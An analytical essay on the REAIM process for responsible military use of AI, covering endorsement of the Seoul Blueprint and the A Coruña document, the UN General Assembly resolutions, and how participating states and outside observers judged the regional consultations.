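Russia had no chance to endorse the Blueprint. The organisers did not invite it, for the second summit in a row, amid international condemnation of its invasion of Ukraine, according to The Korea Times' *Global summit in Seoul calls for guardrails for military use of AI* (2024). Judging by its vote at the UN two months later, Russia would probably not have endorsed it anyway.

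### The vote at the United Nations

The Netherlands and South Korea took the subject from Seoul to the UN General Assembly. Kenya's defence minister had said her country would be in the core group behind the resolution. In November 2024 the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved their draft by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. Russia and North Korea voted against it, according to United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. On 24 December the full Assembly adopted the text by 159 votes to 2 as resolution 79/239, which UNODA's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* calls the first on this topic. Five states abstained and 27 did not vote, according to the record of UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024).

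Neither China nor India was one of the two states that voted against the resolution in committee, and since few states abstained, both most likely voted in favour. Nearly a hundred states that had not endorsed the Blueprint voted for the resolution, though many of them had not attended the Seoul summit.

The UN General Assembly resolution shares much of its substance with the Blueprint. It affirms that international law, including humanitarian and human rights law, applies throughout the life cycle of military AI, and it mentions several of the risks in paragraph 3 of the Blueprint, such as an arms race. Disagreement with these general statements therefore cannot explain why so many states did not endorse the Blueprint. The forum and the procedure probably both mattered. A government at the UN only has to vote on the text before it, whereas endorsing a summit text requires a decision to join.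 The resolution also asks for little beyond further efforts and a report from the secretary-general.

Some states that attended a consultation did not give even this much support. Ethiopia, which attended the one in Nairobi, abstained in committee. Burundi, which also attended, voted against a follow-up resolution in 2025, as did Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States.

### The A Coruña document

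The United States supported the first resolution but voted against the 2025 one, which provided for three days of informal talks among states. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the US delegation said the new text risked starting down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance.

In February 2026, neither the United States nor China endorsed the A Coruña document, *Pathways to Action*. It was the first REAIM document that neither power had endorsed. The share of attending governments that endorsed the outcome document also fell, from 71% in The Hague to about 64% in Seoul, based on the higher attendance figure of 96. In A Coruña it was 53% of 85, including governments that endorsed late.

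*US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) reports that several delegates blamed tension between the United States and its European allies, which had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. The lists give this some support. Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which depend heavily on American protection against Russia, all endorsed in 2023 but not in 2026. However, the six Middle Eastern countries that endorsed in 2023 are also missing in 2026, and transatlantic tension is a less obvious reason for Yemen or Iraq to be absent. RSIS also points to lost momentum, because the summit took place months later than planned.

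Only 33 states are on both the 2023 and 2026 lists, and 25 of them are in Europe. Twelve states are new in 2026, among them Pakistan, the Philippines, Ghana, Senegal, Panama and Kenya. REAIM has therefore won some support in the regions the consultations were meant to reach, but it has lost more states than it has gained.

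## How participants and observers judged the process

The best testimony on how states saw the Seoul process comes from a second round of regional consultations in 2025. Spain, South Korea and the Netherlands convened meetings in Seoul in May, Geneva and Islamabad in June, Nairobi in August and New York in December. France, Pakistan and Kenya co-hosted the Geneva, Islamabad and Nairobi meetings. UNIDIR facilitated the discussions, and part of each meeting let states explain why they had or had not endorsed the Call to Action and the Blueprint. Afina, who again attended every meeting, summarises their answers in her 2026 report.

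Those answers have limits as evidence. South Korea and Spain, the hosts of the second and third summits, funded the study. Afina attributes almost all the reasons to "a few states" or "a number of participants", so readers cannot check them against a government's record. States also gave their reasons to convenors who would soon ask them to endorse another document, and it is easier to blame procedure than politics in that setting. Governments that had lost interest in REAIM probably did not attend. The groups were also small, and the Seoul meeting drew about 40 officials from 12 countries, according to the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs's *REAIM Regional Consultations Held in Asia-Pacific* (2025).

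### Who saw the text, and when

At the 2025 meetings, a few states said they had joined online consultations on the draft Blueprint before the summit and had appreciated the chance. A few others said they saw the text only when they arrived in Seoul. The hosts therefore collected comments online as well as at the regional meetings, and a phrase that matches a regional concern could have come from either. A government that spoke in Nairobi or Santiago but missed the online consultations could not check before the summit how the drafters had used its views.

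Some states wanted the host to circulate the first full draft as early as possible and invite comments. Others warned that the host might be unable to reconcile so many comments. That concern is fair when 90 governments are negotiating, but a host can circulate a draft without promising to accept every amendment. Lack of time more likely explains why some governments had not seen the text. The last regional meeting was on 14 June 2024 and the summit opened on 9 September, which left about twelve weeks to finish a draft, consult on it and let governments clear it.

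A common complaint was that endorsement could require approval from several ministries at several levels, and some governments had no office clearly responsible for military AI. Sometimes different ministries of the same government received separate invitations, which caused friction between them. Officials changed posts and took their knowledge of REAIM with them. Other governments felt they had to complete a national AI strategy before they could endorse an international text.

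Some of the roughly 30 states that did not endorse the Blueprint may therefore have had no objection to it. But slow clearance can explain only part of the gap between attendance and endorsement. Ten of the 45 endorsers of the A Coruña document joined after that summit closed, and 40 of the governments that attended have still not endorsed it.

Participants also raised problems with access to the meetings. A few states wanted to know how the hosts choose whom to invite to the consultations and summits. Many felt that defence officials had been left out, though others praised REAIM for involving both foreign and defence ministries. Some had trouble with visas or with working only in English. Latin American and Caribbean states had their 2025 consultation in New York and online rather than in their own region, and only eight weeks before the summit.

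UN meetings have some of the same problems. Afina and Persi Paoli (2025), in *The Nuts and Bolts of the Governance of Military Artificial Intelligence*, write that visas and travel costs keep representatives of poorer countries away from the talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva. Some delegations there consist entirely of resident diplomats who also handle several other subjects. However, those talks generally have interpretation into the six official UN languages, so REAIM's hosts could largely solve the problem of relying on English by paying for interpretation.

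Several participants saw REAIM as Western-led, and some of them worried about double standards. However, South Korea co-founded the summits, and Kenya and Singapore co-hosted the one in Seoul. According to Lee, the Seoul summit aimed to keep any single nation or entity from dominating the discussion. But most endorsers in both 2023 and 2026 were European or North American, which does little to change the impression of Western leadership. That impression may also sustain itself if it leads governments elsewhere to stay out.

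### Objections to the content

Some Latin American and Caribbean states objected to the clause on human control over nuclear weapons, which the drafters had taken from an earlier text by three nuclear powers. They feared that rules on how to decide on nuclear use could make the weapons seem legitimate. These states belong to a nuclear-weapon-free zone, and their region has long campaigned for prohibition. The drafters added a reference to a world free of nuclear weapons, but this evidently did not reassure the objecting states.

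South Korea could have foreseen this. In *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Palayer and Bruun (2025) report that the United States had removed similar wording from its Political Declaration in 2023 because some states saw it as legitimising nuclear weapons. The organisers could have heard the same objection at the Santiago consultation, three months before the summit, but they asked about priorities and difficulties rather than draft wording.

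Participants from other regions were more favourable, and some called AI and nuclear weapons a "low hanging fruit" for REAIM. However, they meant informal dialogue and regional confidence-building measures, so they were supporting work on the subject rather than the clause. The clause also cannot be the main reason for low support in Latin America and the Caribbean, because only three states from the region endorsed the Call to Action and only three endorsed the A Coruña document, neither of which contains it.

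RSIS offers another explanation for the clause's absence from the A Coruña document, which is that nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on their arsenals. In 2025 they all voted against or abstained on a UN resolution about AI and nuclear risks. That may be their current position, but three of them originally proposed the wording. Afina's evidence makes it plausible that objections from states without nuclear weapons also contributed.

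Many European and North American participants liked how the two documents dealt with risk, including risks that nobody has yet foreseen. Latin American and Caribbean states cited the same passages as a reason for not endorsing the documents. They wanted more emphasis on preventing harm. Some also objected to counting greater lethality as an "opportunity" in a text on responsible AI, although they welcomed uses in logistics, disaster relief and the protection of civilians.

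Afina describes one group of states that thinks responsibility means keeping AI from making force more lethal, and another that thinks modern warfare makes it responsible to adopt AI, within the law. Better drafting would probably not have resolved this disagreement. The Blueprint lists more precise attacks among the benefits of military AI and an arms race among the risks, so each group can object to part of it.

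Some participants thought neither document said enough about the "AI divide", the unequal access to skills, data, computing power and money. According to *Bridging the AI Divide*, many foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which others are built, are biased in non-Western settings, and the skills and resources needed to correct them are scarce. A state that buys such a system for its army may therefore need expertise it does not have. Participants in every region approved of the documents' support for capacity-building. Critics mainly wanted more emphasis on the divide, but some also pointed out that a non-binding text sets the same expectations for states that build advanced AI and for those that cannot.

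The Blueprint hardly deals with insurgents, but a number of participants, notably in Nairobi, welcomed what they saw as an acknowledgement of their concerns about armed groups. Their reaction is some of the best evidence that states recognised their own worries in the outcome documents, even where the wording was general.

Many states, in several regions, preferred to hold formal talks at the UN. They argued that its rules of procedure are clear and that every member can take part in negotiating a text. States with few diplomats also did not want to spread them over two processes. Some states worried that talks held elsewhere would shape their international commitments anyway.

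UN members have made a similar point in writing. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin 2026), a SIPRI yearbook chapter, cites the secretary-general's 2025 report on military AI, which records the view that initiatives outside the UN are useful but risk fragmentation and could undermine more inclusive efforts. But only 31 member states submitted views for that report, about half the number that had endorsed the Blueprint. The comparison is rough, because writing a submission takes more work than endorsing a finished text, but it shows that few states may contribute even when a forum is open to all of them.

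RSIS calls it misleading to blame the UN talks for the weaker support in A Coruña, because the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored the UN resolutions themselves. That shows the two sponsors saw no rivalry between the two processes. But other governments had few experts to send, and many said at the 2025 consultations that they would rather send them to the UN.

In response to these complaints, Afina points out that many states that did not endorse the Blueprint have kept attending the regional consultations. She concludes that these states did not necessarily lack the political will to engage. This is reasonable, though attending a two-day meeting commits a government to very little. Their continued attendance also suggests that they valued the consultations themselves, whatever they thought of the Blueprint.

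### Did the consultations change national policy?

Afina's strongest claim that the consultations helped concerns Africa. Participants in the 2025 Nairobi meeting reported steady progress on national strategies that address military AI, including new AI strategies and reviews of existing cybersecurity doctrines. Many of these efforts began in 2024 or 2025. They took this as a sign that the 2024 consultations had raised awareness and prompted governments to act.

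Other causes explain the timing of the national strategies as well as REAIM does. Many African governments had been waiting for the African Union's continental AI strategy, which was adopted in mid-2024. A wave of national strategies was therefore likely in 2024 and 2025 even without REAIM.

Afina names eight countries whose strategies came up during the 2025 round. Three of them, Egypt, Ghana and Kenya, are African and had attended the 2024 consultation in Nairobi. But she notes that some of the eight documents are general AI strategies that may merely apply to military uses. At least one country on the list also started long before REAIM. India launched its first national AI strategy in 2018, according to *The Strategic Imperative of Inclusion* (Soliman, 2025). Afina does not compare African states that attended in 2024 with those that did not, or identify passages in a national strategy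 that draw on the discussions. Either would be a better test of the consultations' influence.

National policy may also have influenced REAIM. States that already had a position on military AI said it made endorsement easier, and states without one gave the lack of a position as a reason for not endorsing. Ghana and Kenya, which did not endorse the Call to Action but did endorse the A Coruña document, could be examples of governments that felt able to join after writing a policy. If the consultations helped to start that policy work, they may have slowly brought REAIM a few more endorsers without affecting the Blueprint.

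Some participants also said that the Call to Action and the Blueprint were informing their national policies, or that REAIM discussions had contributed to their legal reviews of new weapons. Several mentioned new guidelines for their armed forces. These accounts are more persuasive evidence of influence than the dates of the African strategies because officials were describing their own work, but the countries are not named, so outsiders cannot check them.

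The 2024 consultations had their clearest effect on later consultations. Participants had recommended practical exercises, and in 2025 UNIDIR ran one at every meeting, in which officials and outside experts worked through the purchase and use of fictional military AI systems. Afina and Persi Paoli add that the 2024 meetings helped officials find their counterparts in neighbouring countries, as well as local experts. But they also note that regional meetings take a lot of money and staff, that participants wanted clearer objectives, and that separate regional efforts could fragment global rules.

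### Assessments from outside

Most of the published assessments come from people linked to the process. UNIDIR facilitated the 2025 consultations, and RSIS helped organise the 2024 one in Singapore. SIPRI sent experts to the first round. Soliman wrote for a series published by a commission set up by the Dutch government. These links don't make their judgements wrong, but there seems to be no full independent evaluation of the consultations.

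An RSIS commentary from January 2025 gave the most favourable view. It calls inclusiveness perhaps the most important feature of the consultations, because they gave smaller and poorer countries a voice and a chance to think through their own positions. It is less favourable about the Blueprint, which has no implementation guidance or funding. It suggests making the consultations permanent and funding implementation region by region, since governments may prefer to fund a body they have some influence over. This is a sensible answer to the complaint about lost institutional memory, but it would need resources that states have so far not offered.

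Giacomo Persi Paoli, who heads UNIDIR's security and technology programme, defended the Blueprint's modest content. He told Lee in Seoul that it was "an incremental step forward" and that going "too fast, too soon" could put many countries off. He is probably right about states that oppose new rules. But according to the 2025 testimony, some Latin American and Caribbean governments stayed out because they found the text too weak on preventing harm. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, was more resigned, and told Lee that "we will never have the whole world on board".

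In SIPRI's 2025 yearbook, Palayer and Bruun write that 63 countries "spanning all continents" adopted the Blueprint. That is two more than South Korea announced at the close of the summit, perhaps because of late endorsements. They also report that Russia, which the organisers had not invited, complained two months later that the UN resolution on military AI reflected the views of a "non-inclusive group of states". Russia had its own reasons to complain, but some governments friendlier to REAIM also asked who gets invited and why.

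Soliman argues that countries of the Global South often have little say in talks on military AI, although many of them are in regions where outside powers have helped to spread drone warfare. Without their input, the rules may not fit local conditions. Soliman proposes regional dialogues, among other remedies, which supports the idea behind the consultations, though not necessarily the way the hosts carried it out.

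Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, made the sharpest criticism in *Will REAIM live up to its…aims?* (2024). Shortly before the Seoul summit, the group objected that the summit was also an industry event, with an exhibition of military AI, and that it put the concerns of armed forces and technology companies first. The group also asked whom the "safer tomorrow" in the summit's slogan was for. It preferred the UN General Assembly, where a small minority cannot block a decision.

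Afina's participants and the campaigners had different ideas of inclusion. The participants mostly wanted more contact with industry, because many of their governments expect to buy military AI from abroad and need to know what they are getting. The campaigners were thinking of the civilians on whom armies use it. In 2026 Stop Killer Robots added that battlefield technology often moves into policing and border control. Governments had discussed this overlap in Santiago, but the Blueprint does not include it.

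Kenya will host the next summit in Nairobi on 7–8 April 2027. Harjani (2026), in *Framing Expectations for the Fourth REAIM Summit*, credits the two rounds of consultations with producing a "model of inclusive multilateral dialogue" and wants to expand them so that more states can build expertise. Harjani also thinks the summit should stop treating an outcome document as its main goal. If Kenya agrees, future consultations could be useful to participating states even without influencing a text.
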